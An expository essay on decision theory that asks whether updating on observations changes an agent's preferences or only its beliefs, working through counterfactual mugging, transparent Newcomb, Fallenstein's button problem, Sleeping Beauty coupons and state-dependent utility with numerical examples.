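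Dai says that the perception agent and the narrowing agent both refuse to pay Omega, and that neither is reflectively consistent, meaning each would redesign itself if it could. Commenters were less sure about AIXI, since it is hard to say how anyone would explain Omega's arrangement to it. One commenter offered a simplified AIXI that considers only a heads environment and a tails environment. This version refuses to pay for the same reason as any other updating agent.

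The fixed agent does not have this problem, but Dai doubts that humans started out that way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replied that a brain may not need one, since it could point to the person it is in, just as a file position stored in a computer's memory refers to data on that computer.

Omega's coin may seem too contrived, so Dai offered another example of the trouble a perception agent faces. An egoist is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist hopes the chooser will pick the 2 units for the other copy. If it has an even chance of being either copy, that option is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to it, and the alternative is worth only 0.5. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it will take the 1 unit. The original would therefore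 like to become some other kind of agent before the copying.

This case has no predictor, and the chooser's act causes the other copy's pleasure. In the mugging, no amount of caring was enough without a dependence link, but no such link is needed here. The choice depends only on whether the chooser still cares about the other copy. It chooses the 2 units if its caring weight is above one half, and an egoist's weight is zero.

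### Freezing or rewinding

Dai then considers what an agent should do when it notices that its values shift in this way. A narrowing AI would judge by its present values and *freeze* them, turning itself into an agent that keeps those values permanently. A human might instead judge by what Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", decide that letting observations change one's values was a mistake from the start, and *rewind* their values to what they were before the change. Rewinding to before the first observation would leave them with no selfishness.

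Suppose the chooser in the copying case thinks about this only after it receives the offer. If it freezes its values then, it takes the 1 unit, because it has locked in concern for itself alone, although it will stay loyal to any later copies of itself. If it rewinds to the moment before the copying, it gives away the 2 units, as it would have if it had frozen its values before the copying. The effect of freezing thus depends on when the agent happens to think of it, which seems a poor basis for a permanent set of values. Rewinding has to stop somewhere too, and there is no obvious place to stop in the narrowing agent's history short of caring about everyone.

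Dai drew no firm conclusion. He allowed that people might even keep their inconsistent way of deciding because they value one that isn't too alien. In a 2024 exchange with Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of updatelessness, he still held much the same position. He argued that someone who resolves to freeze today's outlook can also reflect that they would have frozen an earlier one at fifteen if they had known about the idea, and that their failure to do so was a historical accident they are free to correct. DiGiovanni answered that this failure is a mistake only from the standpoint of a hypothetical earlier self, which isn't his standpoint. Another participant asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had the power to lock in its outlook.

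### How much "selfish" settles

Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2014 post on selfishness and updateless decision theory that "selfish" does not specify a single utility function. An ordinary selfish man values one continuous line of his own future selves and not other people's. These values determine what he wants only in worlds without copying or similar oddities, and he can extend them to other worlds in more than one way.

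Armstrong's example is a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails, in separate rooms. Each new person can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. One buyer, Jack, thinks that on heads the machine might have created either him or his double Roger, and he doesn't care about worlds without Jack in them. His expected gain from buying is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x), so he pays up to two thirds of a pound. A second buyer thinks that an exact double of him would be him. His expected gain is 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x), so he pays up to half a pound. Both buyers have consistent preferences over all possible worlds, and in everyday life both are simply selfish.

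This supports Christiano's view that part of the dispute is verbal. Our ordinary idea of selfishness does not cover a man with two successors. Some ways of extending it imply that he wants the same thing at 8:01 as at 7, and others imply that he doesn't. One commenter doubted that all the extensions are equally good. Two early humans who agree that sparrows and crows are birds may disagree about whether a penguin is one, but that doesn't prove there is no best answer.

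Armstrong also found an odd result for an agent that reasons causally and values its own future selves but no other copies. If it expects to be duplicated, it wants the duplicates to value each other, which they will not do if they inherit its selfish preferences. It therefore has to give its successors different selfish preferences to preserve what it wants overall.

### Whether only beliefs change

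In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni accepts that a person's earlier and later selves mostly share the same values, and says they differ in their evidence. He follows Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you now and you in an hour as separate decision-makers, and the later one has no duty to carry out the earlier one's plan. In transparent Newcomb, both selves would like the big box to be full, but the later one has seen that it is empty and can't make it any more likely to be full.

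To illustrate this, he imagines that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, arrives after a driver has brought you out of the desert to a city. The driver, who is too frail to do any harm, demands that she burn $5. DiGiovanni sees no more reason for you to pay once you are safe than for her to burn the money. Her refusal would hardly suggest that she had stopped caring about you. But it is also consistent with a reply open to Christiano, that she cares about the child who survived but not about a merely possible child whom the driver would have left in the desert.

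A reader can accept that the two selves disagree without settling why. According to *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, you should commit beforehand to taking one box if you can, but take both boxes at the moment of choice. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz considers Newcomb Insurance, a problem in which an agent's separate choices fail to add up to the best plan. That would be easy to understand if the agent's preferences at each point conflicted, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but its basic desires about what the world should be like seem to stay the same throughout. So even if updating does change preferences, not all dynamic inconsistency comes from such changes.

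### Learning and interference

One commenter objected that "preference shift" is a poor name for updates that make people better at being what they already are, for example by helping them make decisions more effectively. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul's related distinction between epistemically transformative experiences, which teach somebody something, and personally transformative ones, which change what they value.

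Christiano's claim is compatible with this, because an updating agent uses an observation to choose a suitable act and also stops counting the worlds the observation excludes. The updateless agent in Dai's urn uses its observation to choose too, since it answers 4/9 after one red ball. Only ceasing to count the excluded worlds could be a change of preferences.

Dai asked whether, if the technology existed, Christiano should prevent the change by altering his brain so that his future selves went on caring about both copies. Christiano thought one would want to resolve to do so, but he was unsure whether it would be worthwhile unless it were very easy. He was more confident that if a person's preferences will turn into either A or B by chance, it would be worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture instead, because the person's present values are a reasonable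 compromise between the possible later selves. Another commenter thought locking in one's future values looked a lot like brainwashing someone into agreement. Christiano agreed that one should generally respect the values of one's successors as one respects other people's, but thought transparent Newcomb was an unusually clear exception.

A third commenter questioned how much of the gain comes from compromise. Very similar future selves could often arrange trades that benefit all of them without interference, each reasoning that the others will decide as it does. Locking in one's values also influences which selves come to exist, and it imposes one-way transfers from selves well placed to help to selves well placed to benefit, at an exchange rate the present self has chosen. In Dai's copying case, the chooser loses 1 unit, the other copy gains 2, and nobody compensates the chooser. The commenter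 still thought locking in values was good on balance, but believed that mutually beneficial trades made up only a small part of the benefit.

### From real duplicates to possible selves

Christiano uses the two-city case to answer people who say that only beliefs changed when the bell rang in the one-city case. The answer works only if the cases are alike, but they differ importantly in what the man who hears the bell learns. In the two-city case, he already knew that there were two men and that one of them would hear it, so he learns only which man he is. In the one-city case, he learns what the world is like.

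Suppose a man has a fixed utility function that counts each stubbed toe as −1, whoever's it is. In the one-city case, at 7 a.m., a toe stubbed if the bell rings lowers his expected utility by 0.5, and so does a toe stubbed if it doesn't. At 8:01, after he has heard the bell, the first lowers it by 1 and the second by nothing. Ordinary updating therefore reproduces Christiano's change of mind without changing the man's preferences. In the two-city case, each toe lowers his utility by 1 both before and after the bell, because both toes exist, so he stays indifferent. Someone who stops being indifferent in that case must have preferences that have changed or that refer to "me". The two-city case shows that Christiano has indexical preferences, but not that they contribute to his change of mind in the one-city case.

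The step is easier if the other possible selves are real. *The Anthropic Trilemma* compares copying a conscious computer program to tossing a quantum coin, since the program continues in two places and the person who tosses the coin continues in two branches of the universe. If a quantum coin decides whether the bell rings, both Pauls exist, and the one-city case has the same structure as the two-city case. A Paul who wants the other to have the stubbed toe is showing his indexical preferences. But if the bell either rings or doesn't, and there is only one Paul, he may have changed only his beliefs. The same is true of someone who refuses to pay Omega in Nesov's version of the mugging, which leaves out the real twin. Christiano's reading is still possible in these cases, but the cases with duplicates don't prove it.

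## When ceasing to care gives the same choices as updating

If updating amounts to ceasing to care about some worlds, an agent that ceases to care about them should make the same choices as one that updates. Benja Fallenstein checked this in a 2014 sequel to *SUDT* by stating each as a rule and comparing their choices. The two rules agree whenever the agent's policy doesn't affect how likely the agent is to make the observation, but they can disagree when it does.

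### Two rules and one divisor

In the formulas so far, an observation either fitted a world or didn't, whatever the agent's policy. That is true of the counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for $100 on tails whether or not you would pay. It is false of transparent Newcomb, where people who would always leave the small box usually see a full big box and everyone else usually sees an empty one. To cover both cases, let e(w, π) be 1 if the agent exists in world w and makes the observation x there when its policy is π, and 0 otherwise. The prior probability of making the observation under π is then

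P(x | π) = Σ_w P(w) · e(w, π)

The updating agent rescales by this total, so it gives a policy the score

Updating: [Σ_w P(w) · e(w, π) · U(w, π)] / P(x | π)

Fallenstein's other rule, which he calls pseudo-Bayesian, never changes a probability. Its agent uses the prior throughout, but treats every world where it doesn't exist as the maker of this observation as worth zero:

Ceasing to care: Σ_w P(w) · e(w, π) · U(w, π)

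This is the updateless formula with an altered utility function, e × U in place of U.

The updating agent's score for a policy is the score given by the agent that has ceased to care, divided by P(x | π). If P(x | π) is the same positive number for every policy, dividing by it doesn't change which policy scores highest, so the two agents make the same choices. In the mugging, the probability of tails is 0.5 whatever your policy. Paying scores −100 for the updating agent and −50 for the agent that has ceased to care, while refusing scores 0 for both, so both refuse. The same holds for Christiano's bell, since nothing he does affects whether it rings.

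The caring weights depended on the same condition, since they too came from dividing by the probability of the observation.

### When the policy affects the observation

Suppose policy A leads to the observation with prior probability 0.1 and policy B leads to it with prior probability 0.5. In the worlds where the agent makes the observation, its average utility is 10 under policy A and 4 under policy B.

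| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 10 | 4 | A |
| Ceasing to care | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | B |
| Updating, every utility lowered by 5 | 5 | −1 | A |
| Ceasing to care, every utility lowered by 5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | A |

The updating agent evaluates its options by its average utility in the worlds where it makes the observation. The other agent uses something more like a total, so B gets credit for making the agent five times as likely to exist as this observer.

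The bottom two rows should not change either agent's choice. As Fallenstein notes in *SUDT*, a utility function still represents the same preferences when you add the same constant to all its values. The updating agent's scores both fall by 5, and it still chooses A. The other agent's scores fall by 5 × P(x | π), which is 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, so it switches.

It switches because lowering the utilities of the worlds that contain it left the zero for the other worlds where it was. Before the change, not existing as the observer was worse than the average life under B, and afterwards it was better. So the zero was never a neutral placeholder. It was a judgement about how good it is for the agent not to be there. If M is that value on the original scale, the rule becomes

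Σ_w P(w) · e(w, π) · U(w, π) + (1 − P(x | π)) · M

and A scores 1 + 0.9M while B scores 2 + 0.5M. The agent prefers A if M is above 2.5 and B if it is below.

No fixed M makes this agent match the updating one in every problem. For any M, we can construct a problem with two policies that both give utilities above M, where the worse policy is far more likely to lead to the observation. The agent will choose the worse policy. To match updating everywhere, M would have to vary with the policy, for instance by always equalling the average utility of the worlds that contain the observer. But then M would rise whenever those worlds improved, even if nothing changed in the worlds whose utility it is supposed to represent.

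### What economists do with the same number

The constant M also appears in health economics. Rosen (1988), in *The value of changes in life expectancy*, considers a person without heirs who survives with probability p, gets utility a(c) from consumption c if he lives, and gets a constant M if he dies. His expected utility is p · a(c) + (1 − p) · M. Subtracting M from the utility of both states leaves p · u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M, and doesn't change the ranking of gambles. This is Fallenstein's second rule with survival as the observation. Setting the utility of death to zero doesn't change any choice here because u already measures the utility of living relative to death.

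Adding a constant to utility can change choices. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, set utility after death at zero and point out that such a constant has no effect on a consumer's choices in many other settings. In their model, the constant makes a longer life more valuable relative to consumption. Their explanation of why health takes a growing share of spending relies on this effect, as does their projection that the best share for the United States will probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of the century.

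For economists, then, M is an ordinary preference. A person about to take a risk can say how bad it would be to die, and the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay are some evidence of how strongly people feel about it. An updating agent has no corresponding preference to measure, because two updating agents with the same utilities for the worlds they might be in would make the same choices even if they had different views about not existing.

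Ceasing to care and updating differ most when a policy makes the observation impossible. Fallenstein imagines that Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. The agent that ceases to care presses if the resulting world has a utility above zero, so its decision depends entirely on where the zero is set. The updating rule gives no score for not pressing, because it would have to divide by a probability of zero. *Coherent Care*, a recent essay sympathetic to updateless choice, describes the same problem in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. An agent that would leave the small box even if it saw that the big one was empty never sees an empty big one. The essay's remedy is to judge a whole decision procedure by how well it does when placed in the problem, so what the procedure would do in a situation it never meets doesn't count against it.

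### The button

In Fallenstein's other example, the two rules agree, and he thinks both are plainly wrong. Omega has kept you in suspension since 2014 and wakes you in 2100. It gives you a box with a red button, and pressing the button gives you a headache for a day. (The harm in Fallenstein's own version is far worse.) Omega explains that either humanity is flourishing and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you would not. In any other case, Omega would still have woken you, but without giving you the button.

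Let flourishing be worth 1,000, extinction 0, and the headache −1. Suppose flourishing and extinction were equally likely beforehand, and that Omega predicts correctly 99% of the time.

| Rule | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | 0.99 × 999 + 0.01 × (−1) = 989 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |
| Ceasing to care | 494.5 | 5 |
| Updateless | 499.5 | 500 |

The updating agent presses because, among people who hold the button, those who press it nearly always live in a flourishing world. The agent that ceases to care must also press, since the chance of being given the button is one half under either policy. For the same reason, no choice of M will change its decision. But pressing doesn't help humanity. It affects only when Omega hands over the button and whether you get a headache. The updateless agent expects 500 from flourishing under either policy, subtracts the expected headache from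 pressing, and so doesn't press.

One commenter disagreed with Fallenstein and thought that pressing the button still sounded right, at least for anyone who leaves the small box in Newcomb's problem. Another distinguished the two cases by considering what you would commit to beforehand. Committing to leave the small box gets the predictor to put money in the big one, whereas committing to press the button gives you the headache without helping humanity.

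The button problem also counts only against updating combined with evidential reasoning, not against updating in general. Fallenstein's updating agent recalculates the probability that humanity survived for each policy it considers, as an evidential agent would. A causal agent that has updated on holding the button keeps that probability fixed while it compares the two acts. Pressing then loses 1 and gains nothing, so the agent doesn't press.

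Fallenstein also considered a revised rule, under which the agent rules out a world only if no policy would have led to the observation there. In the button problem this rules out nothing, because some policy leads to the button in every world. If humanity flourishes, a presser gets the button when Omega predicts correctly, and a non-presser gets it when Omega is wrong. If humanity is extinct, the reverse holds. The revised rule therefore gives the updateless answer. Fallenstein rejected it as ad hoc, because whether a world is ruled out would depend on which acts are listed as the agent's options.

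### Real preferences or a device

Anyone who wants to say that updating is really ceasing to care has to say what the zeros are. Fallenstein sees two possibilities.

The zeros may reflect what the agent really wants, in which case it should maximise e × U with the updateless rule and press the button. Fallenstein accepts this, because a decision theory should serve preferences rather than correct them, but thinks almost nobody has such preferences. The agent would have to be completely indifferent to a person who was exactly like it until five seconds ago and then didn't get a button. In the discussion under *SUDT*, Fallenstein imagined being a merely possible person whose choices could still influence the real world, and found that such a person would not completely stop caring about that world.

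The physically selfish agent in Armstrong's (2011) *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* has nearly these preferences. She gives a utility of zero to a world where only her double exists. Jack, who ignored worlds without Jack in them, was an agent of this kind. Assigning zero to that world causes no trouble in the coupon problem, because the coin and the machine determine who exists, and buying a coupon doesn't affect that. Armstrong adds that selfishness isn't a stable concept, since agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggested that updating on one's own existence might be correct for people with indexical values, but wondered whether it is correct to have such values.

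The zeros may instead be only a mathematical device for reproducing updating. Then the agent needs a value for not existing, which ordinary updating never uses. Fallenstein could find this value in intuitions about what is good, but not in intuitions about learning from evidence. The device also fails to reproduce updating whenever the policy affects the observation, as policies A and B show. Fallenstein objected in the comments that it would be very odd to adopt these utilities just to capture an intuition about updating, and then let a new number influence one's decisions.

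Having found no better way to implement updating in problems with predictors, Fallenstein gave up on it in general.

### Changing beliefs instead of utilities

Later work suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least for causal agents. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) keep the agent's utilities fixed and change its beliefs about where it is. They use the original Newcomb's problem, with a visible $1,000 and a closed box that may hold $1,000,000. As in the mugging, an agent that may be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to give up money, because leaving the $1,000 may cause the predictor to fill the closed box.

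Suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time. Cooper and colleagues model it as tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads and consulting a simulation on tails. Tails produces two copies of the agent, one real and one simulated, while heads produces only the real one. An agent who uses thirding, one way of forming beliefs in such cases, counts all three copies equally and so gives a probability of one third to being simulated. By purely causal reasoning, leaving the $1,000 is then better by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $332,667.

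They prove that a generalised version of this method always allows a causal agent to choose the policy that looked best beforehand, provided that the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probability of each act. The method may allow other policies too. When the predictor's behaviour jumps, no reasonable account of such beliefs works in some problems. Within those limits, an agent can learn from its observations and act on its earlier plan without changing what it values.

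### Christiano's boxes

The claim that updating changes preferences therefore holds up well in the mugging and the one-city case, where the two rules must give the same choices. Transparent Newcomb is a harder case because a person's policy affects what they see. In the earlier version, the big box holds up to $10,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

Someone who sees an empty big box takes the small one under both rules. An agent that has ceased to care scores taking it at 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and leaving it at 0. But if M is above about $1,010, this agent leaves the $1,000, because that policy makes it less likely to see an empty box. So Christiano's account of why a selfish person takes the money requires a low M as well as ceasing to care about the luckier versions.

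An updating agent that sees a full big box also takes the small one. Now consider an agent that has stopped caring about everyone who sees an empty box, and that accepts the link between its choice and the prediction. It values leaving the small box at 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900 and taking it at 0.01 × $11,000 = $110. It therefore leaves the small box, and would take it only if M were above about $9,990.

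Christiano could answer that the person seeing the full box cares how well such people do on average, and has no wish to make them more likely. That gives exactly the same choice as updating, because the average is the total divided by P(x | π). But an agent can't express this concern by giving each world its own utility, because how much one world counts depends on how probable the others are, and the agent has to update to find that out.

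## Whether weights on possible worlds are beliefs or values

We can't tell from the refuser's choices whether the coin changed their preferences or only their beliefs, because an expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, and many different pairs of probability and utility have the same product.

### Two stallholders

Ann runs a market stall and is deciding what to sell tomorrow. She thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Beth, who has the stall next door, gives rain half as much weight as Ann does, but money she earns in the rain is worth twice as much to her because her other job pays nothing on wet days.

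| | Ann: rain (0.5) | Ann: sun (0.5) | Ann's total | Beth: rain (0.25) | Beth: sun (0.5) | Beth's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 16 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Sandwiches | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Both women sell ice cream, and both rank umbrellas above sandwiches. Beth's weights add up to 0.75, so her probabilities are one third for rain and two thirds for sun. Using those probabilities would multiply all her totals by the same amount, which wouldn't change her ranking. Adding more goods to the table wouldn't distinguish the two women, because Beth's larger utilities always cancel her smaller weight.

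The same trade works with any number of worlds, as you can divide a world's probability by any positive number and multiply every utility in that world by the same number. It doesn't work on a world with zero probability, since zero times any utility is zero. An updating agent that has seen tails gives the heads world zero probability, which is why the caring-weight agent had to count its counterfactual self's money as part of the tails world's value.

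A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage seems to rule this out. As Price (2008) summarises it in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, if an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, they fit only one set of probabilities and one utility function, apart from the choice of the utility function's zero and scale. But Savage assumed that a consequence has the same utility in every state. If the consequence is money, Beth doesn't meet that condition.

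Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in a 1990 paper on state-dependent utility that we can't tell from choices whether an outcome is equally valuable in every state. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between getting $1 if the rate is 100 and $1 if the rate is 200. If a dollar is equally valuable to him at both rates, he thinks the rates are equally likely. In yen, he is indifferent between getting 100 yen if the rate is 100 and 200 yen if the rate is 200. If a yen is equally valuable to him at both rates, he thinks a rate of 100 is twice as likely as a rate of 200. So the same choices imply that the probability of a rate of 100 is either one half or two thirds, depending on which currency we assume has the same value to him at both rates.

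One remedy is to consider hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler and co-authors, 1983) proposes axioms that include the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. For example, we could ask the stallholders what they would sell if the chance of rain were 45%. Ann would still choose ice cream, at 5.5 against 4.15 for umbrellas. Beth would switch to umbrellas, at 7.75 against 5.5. We can infer their utilities from these answers, and then their real probabilities from what they actually sell. The drawback is that neither woman believes the chance is 45%, so we have to trust what they say about choices they will never make.

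Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem, leaves even more room to change probabilities and utilities together without changing the agent's preferences. In that theory the agent ranks events, such as "it rains and I sell umbrellas", and each event has a probability and a utility. In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski pictures an event as an arrow. Its horizontal length is the event's probability and its height is probability times utility, so its slope is the utility. If you rotate all the arrows by the same small angle, the probabilities and utilities change, but the slopes stay in the same order, so the agent's ranking stays the same.

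Slanting the arrows also leaves the agent's ranking of events unchanged. Suppose a good event has a utility of 1 and a bad event has a utility of −1, each with a probability of 0.5. An arrow's length is the event's probability, and its height is the probability times the utility. Adding half of each arrow's height to its length gives the good event a probability of 0.75 and a utility of two thirds, and the bad event a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −2. The agent now thinks the good event is more likely and minds the bad event more.

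Demski thinks this suits the way people compare things, since it asks only for preferences given one's current beliefs. According to a comment on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, extra conditions make the probability function unique again, such as requiring the agent to judge directly which events are more likely, or requiring that utilities have no upper or lower limit, because then any slant would give some event a negative probability. *Realism and representations in decision theory* adds that even a "unique" probability function is unique only for one way of combining it with utilities. You could distort all of someone's degrees of belief and get the same choices from a rule that undoes the distortion.

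### Caring more about some worlds

Later in 2009, the year in which he proposed the updateless rule, Dai asked what the weights on possible worlds are supposed to mean. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists four answers, all of which he had considered or held at some point:

- Only one world is real, and the weight is how strongly you believe it is this one. But it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would have to be very lucky to be here.
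- All possible worlds are real, and the weight is how strongly you believe you are in this one. But before you have observed anything, you have no reason to favour any world, and you can't give them all equal weight.
- Worlds are real to different degrees, and the weight is how real this one is. The degrees seem just as arbitrary.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weight is how much you care about this one.

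Dai leaned towards the last answer, which treats the weights as values, because values are allowed to be arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, and he could not find one that contains no information. One well-known candidate treats the history of the world as the output of a universal computer given random input, which favours histories that short programs can produce. But somebody has to choose the computer, and that choice adds information. Appealing to a sensible prior that evolution built into our genes doesn't help, because we could trust that prior only if evolution had itself worked roughly like an updating process, and then we would have to ask what prior evolution started from. Dai admitted that treating the weights as values turns the choice of a prior into one more hard problem about values, which may never be solved.

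If he is right, the updateless agent that counts the heads world after seeing tails still cares about that world, much as on McAllister's intermediate view, except that the heads world is also real. Dai regarded ordinary updating as an approximation to this that works in most situations.

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, took the idea further in a 2014 dialogue. One speaker describes creatures that have evolved inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and are struggling to stop a doomsday device. The other speaker hopes they survive. He still hopes so after hearing that the simulation has been cancelled, because he cares about what the rules would lead to whether or not anybody runs them. He cares much less after hearing that the rules take millions of bits to write down.

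This speaker cares more about simple worlds, so he prepares for simple things to happen, and he asks how that differs from expecting them. He sees no need for the idea that some worlds exist and others don't. His friend asks whether it isn't surprising that our world looks so simple. He replies that calling it surprising assumes a probability measure over worlds, and he denies that there is one.

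*I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Fallenstein, posting as Benya, 2014) points out that many complicated worlds happen to look simple to the people in them. If all of these worlds are equally real, someone who sees a simple world should think it is probably complicated, and should act as if it were simple only because they care more about the case in which it is. They would then behave like someone who believes in simple laws, even though their own beliefs point the other way. One commenter answered that most complicated worlds would also look complicated, so the view still doesn't explain why ours looks simple.

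### Whether a prior is a matter of taste

A reader of Dai's post objected that if the weights are values, a creationist and a scientifically minded atheist differ only in taste. Since horrible things happen to people in the scientific world, including death, the reader asked why we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which gives all the weight to worlds where everything turns out well.

Dai replied that your weights are what they are, whatever you think they are, and that you presumably don't care only about the worlds that go your way. In Dai's view, you don't choose a more convenient prior for the same reason that you don't rewrite your utility function to make everything infinitely good. The reader objected that there are infinitely many worlds where he gets what he wants, and others where people get what they want in proportion to how much red body paint they wear, so he saw no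 reason to worry about the ones that obey simple laws. Dai then asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he had a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, he already cares more about the simple worlds. The reader said he would have to think about it.

The lottery answer works well against someone who proposes to *switch* to a wishful prior. Suppose a $2 ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $1 million. By his present weights, the ticket is worth 10 cents. If he raised the weight on winning worlds to 1%, he would value the ticket at $10,000 and buy as many as he could. By his present weights he would lose $1.90 on each, which gives him a reason not to switch.

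This answer is weaker against somebody who was wishful all along. We would normally tell such a person that he is wrong about lotteries and show him the results of past draws. If his weights are values, he can agree about every past draw and carry on as before, and we can say only that his concerns are unusual. Dai accepts this and says that choosing the weights is a job for moral philosophy, like choosing a utility function.

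Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, thought the method could rescue too many theories. Suppose you believe that a teapot is orbiting between Mars and Jupiter, and that the universe is so big that every physically possible thing happens somewhere in it. Some copies of you then live near such a teapot. You could say that you care more about those copies, and your behaviour would be as sensible as anyone's. Garrabrant agreed that there is no objective difference between this and his own position. He compared his position to his view that killing is really bad, which he holds even though he doesn't think an objective principle makes it so.

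Kokotajlo then imagined physicists who disagree about which worlds are simple and therefore make different predictions about an expensive experiment. Under Garrabrant's view, their disagreement is ethical, and the result wouldn't settle it. The physicists who turned out wrong would say that they hadn't predicted anything and had only cared more about the other outcome.

An updateless physicist has a plan for each experimental result, and the plan for the actual result depends on the weights of the worlds that fit it. Physicists whose prediction failed would therefore build their next machine just as an updating physicist with the same starting weights would. They could still avoid admitting a mistake. Whether that matters depends on what predictions are for, and many scientists would say that a prediction differs from a wish mainly because it is open to such mistakes.

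Dai was cautious about making simplicity a value. In the same discussion he suggested that our brains contain too little information for the way we spread concern over all possible worlds to differ much from the universal computer's prior. An agent with that prior would therefore look roughly reasonable to us even if its values were wrong by our standards. He thought the prior might distract from working out what it means to have certain values.

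### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

The effect of concern on choices can be measured as a price in *Sleeping Beauty*, a standard puzzle about uncertainty over where or when one is. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She doesn't know which day it is when she wakes. Some philosophers think she should then give tails a probability of one half, and others think two thirds.

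Armstrong avoids the question. He gives the coin its ordinary probability of one half throughout, assumes that Beauty makes the same choice each time she wakes, and asks what she wants. Each time she wakes, she may pay x pounds for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The results of buying it depend on how she adds up the interests of her two awakenings.

| Beauty's concern | Heads | Tails | Value beforehand | Highest price |
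|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for all awakenings | −x | 2(1 − x) | 1 − 1.5x | £2/3 |
| Average per awakening | −x | 1 − x | 0.5 − x | £1/2 |

Beauty pays 65 pence without thinking tails more likely than heads and without having updated on anything, though an observer who assumed she was an ordinary self-interested gambler would conclude that she thought tails more likely. On Sunday, when she could buy only one coupon, either sort of Beauty would pay up to 50 pence for it. Once she is in the experiment, the Beauty with total concern pays more because she counts a win on tails twice.

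It isn't obvious how much Beauty ought to care about her other awakening. Armstrong doubts that Monday's Beauty would automatically give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's could have three. If the experimenters instead created one person on heads and two on tails, as in his coupon example with Jack and Roger, those people might feel no loyalty to each other.

If Beauty averages over everyone she cares about, the most she will pay can even depend on how many of them are outside the experiment. With no outsiders, she pays up to 50 pence. With one, her limit is 4/7 of a pound, about 57 pence, and with ten it is about 65 pence. As the number grows, the limit approaches the 67 pence she would pay if she cared about the total instead of the average. Her opinion of the coin shouldn't depend on the number of outsiders, so the change in price must come from her values.

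Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such cases. The usual arguments for assigning probabilities rely on bets, and here bets don't determine a probability until we know how the agent at each awakening values the others. He also notes that an evidential agent who assigns tails a probability of one half generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent who assigns it two thirds, so we couldn't infer either the agent's probability or its decision theory from its behavior.

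Beauty's case partly supports Dai, because it shows that a weight in a decision can look like a belief even though it comes from concern. But on tails both of her awakenings actually happen, so her case, like the two cities, provides little evidence about concern for someone who never existed.

### Ways to keep them apart

The economist Robin Hanson accepted that many pairs of probabilities and utilities lead to the same choices, and proposed picking the pair in which probabilities are about the world and utilities are about you. Under this convention, a pattern in your choices belongs in the utilities if changes in you explain it, and in the probabilities if changes in what you believe about the world explain it. He saw nothing irrational in utilities that change over time. His opponent doubted that the line was so clean, since people's beliefs also change when they change and the world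 doesn't, and suspected that the true boundary between the objective and subjective parts of preference lay elsewhere.

Hanson's convention gives a clear answer for the person who refuses to pay Omega. The only thing that happened was that a coin landed tails, which is a fact about the world, so the refuser's beliefs changed. The convention is less helpful in the case of the two cities, where the man who hears the bell learns only which man he is, and it is hard to say whether that is a fact about him or about the world.

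Another approach is to ask which weights respond to evidence. Suppose nobody has calculated a certain distant digit of pi. You would pay a penny to protect your family from some disaster if the digit is even, and another to protect them if it's odd, although one of these cases is mathematically impossible. Once you calculate the digit and find that it's even, you stop paying for the odd case, so you paid the second penny out of ignorance rather than concern for a second world. An updateless agent keeps giving weight to the odd world even after learning that the digit is even, so by this test its prior behaves more like a value than a belief.

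Evidence does not, however, separate Ann from Beth. If a forecast of rain is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, hearing it raises Ann's probability of rain from one half to two thirds and Beth's from one third to one half. Both switch to umbrellas. The test can show that some part of a weight responds to the world, but not how much of the weight was belief to begin with. The updateless agent complicates the test further, because its answers about Dai's urn respond to each ball and only its starting weights stay fixed. An updating agent can't change its original prior either, but it no longer uses that prior after updating.

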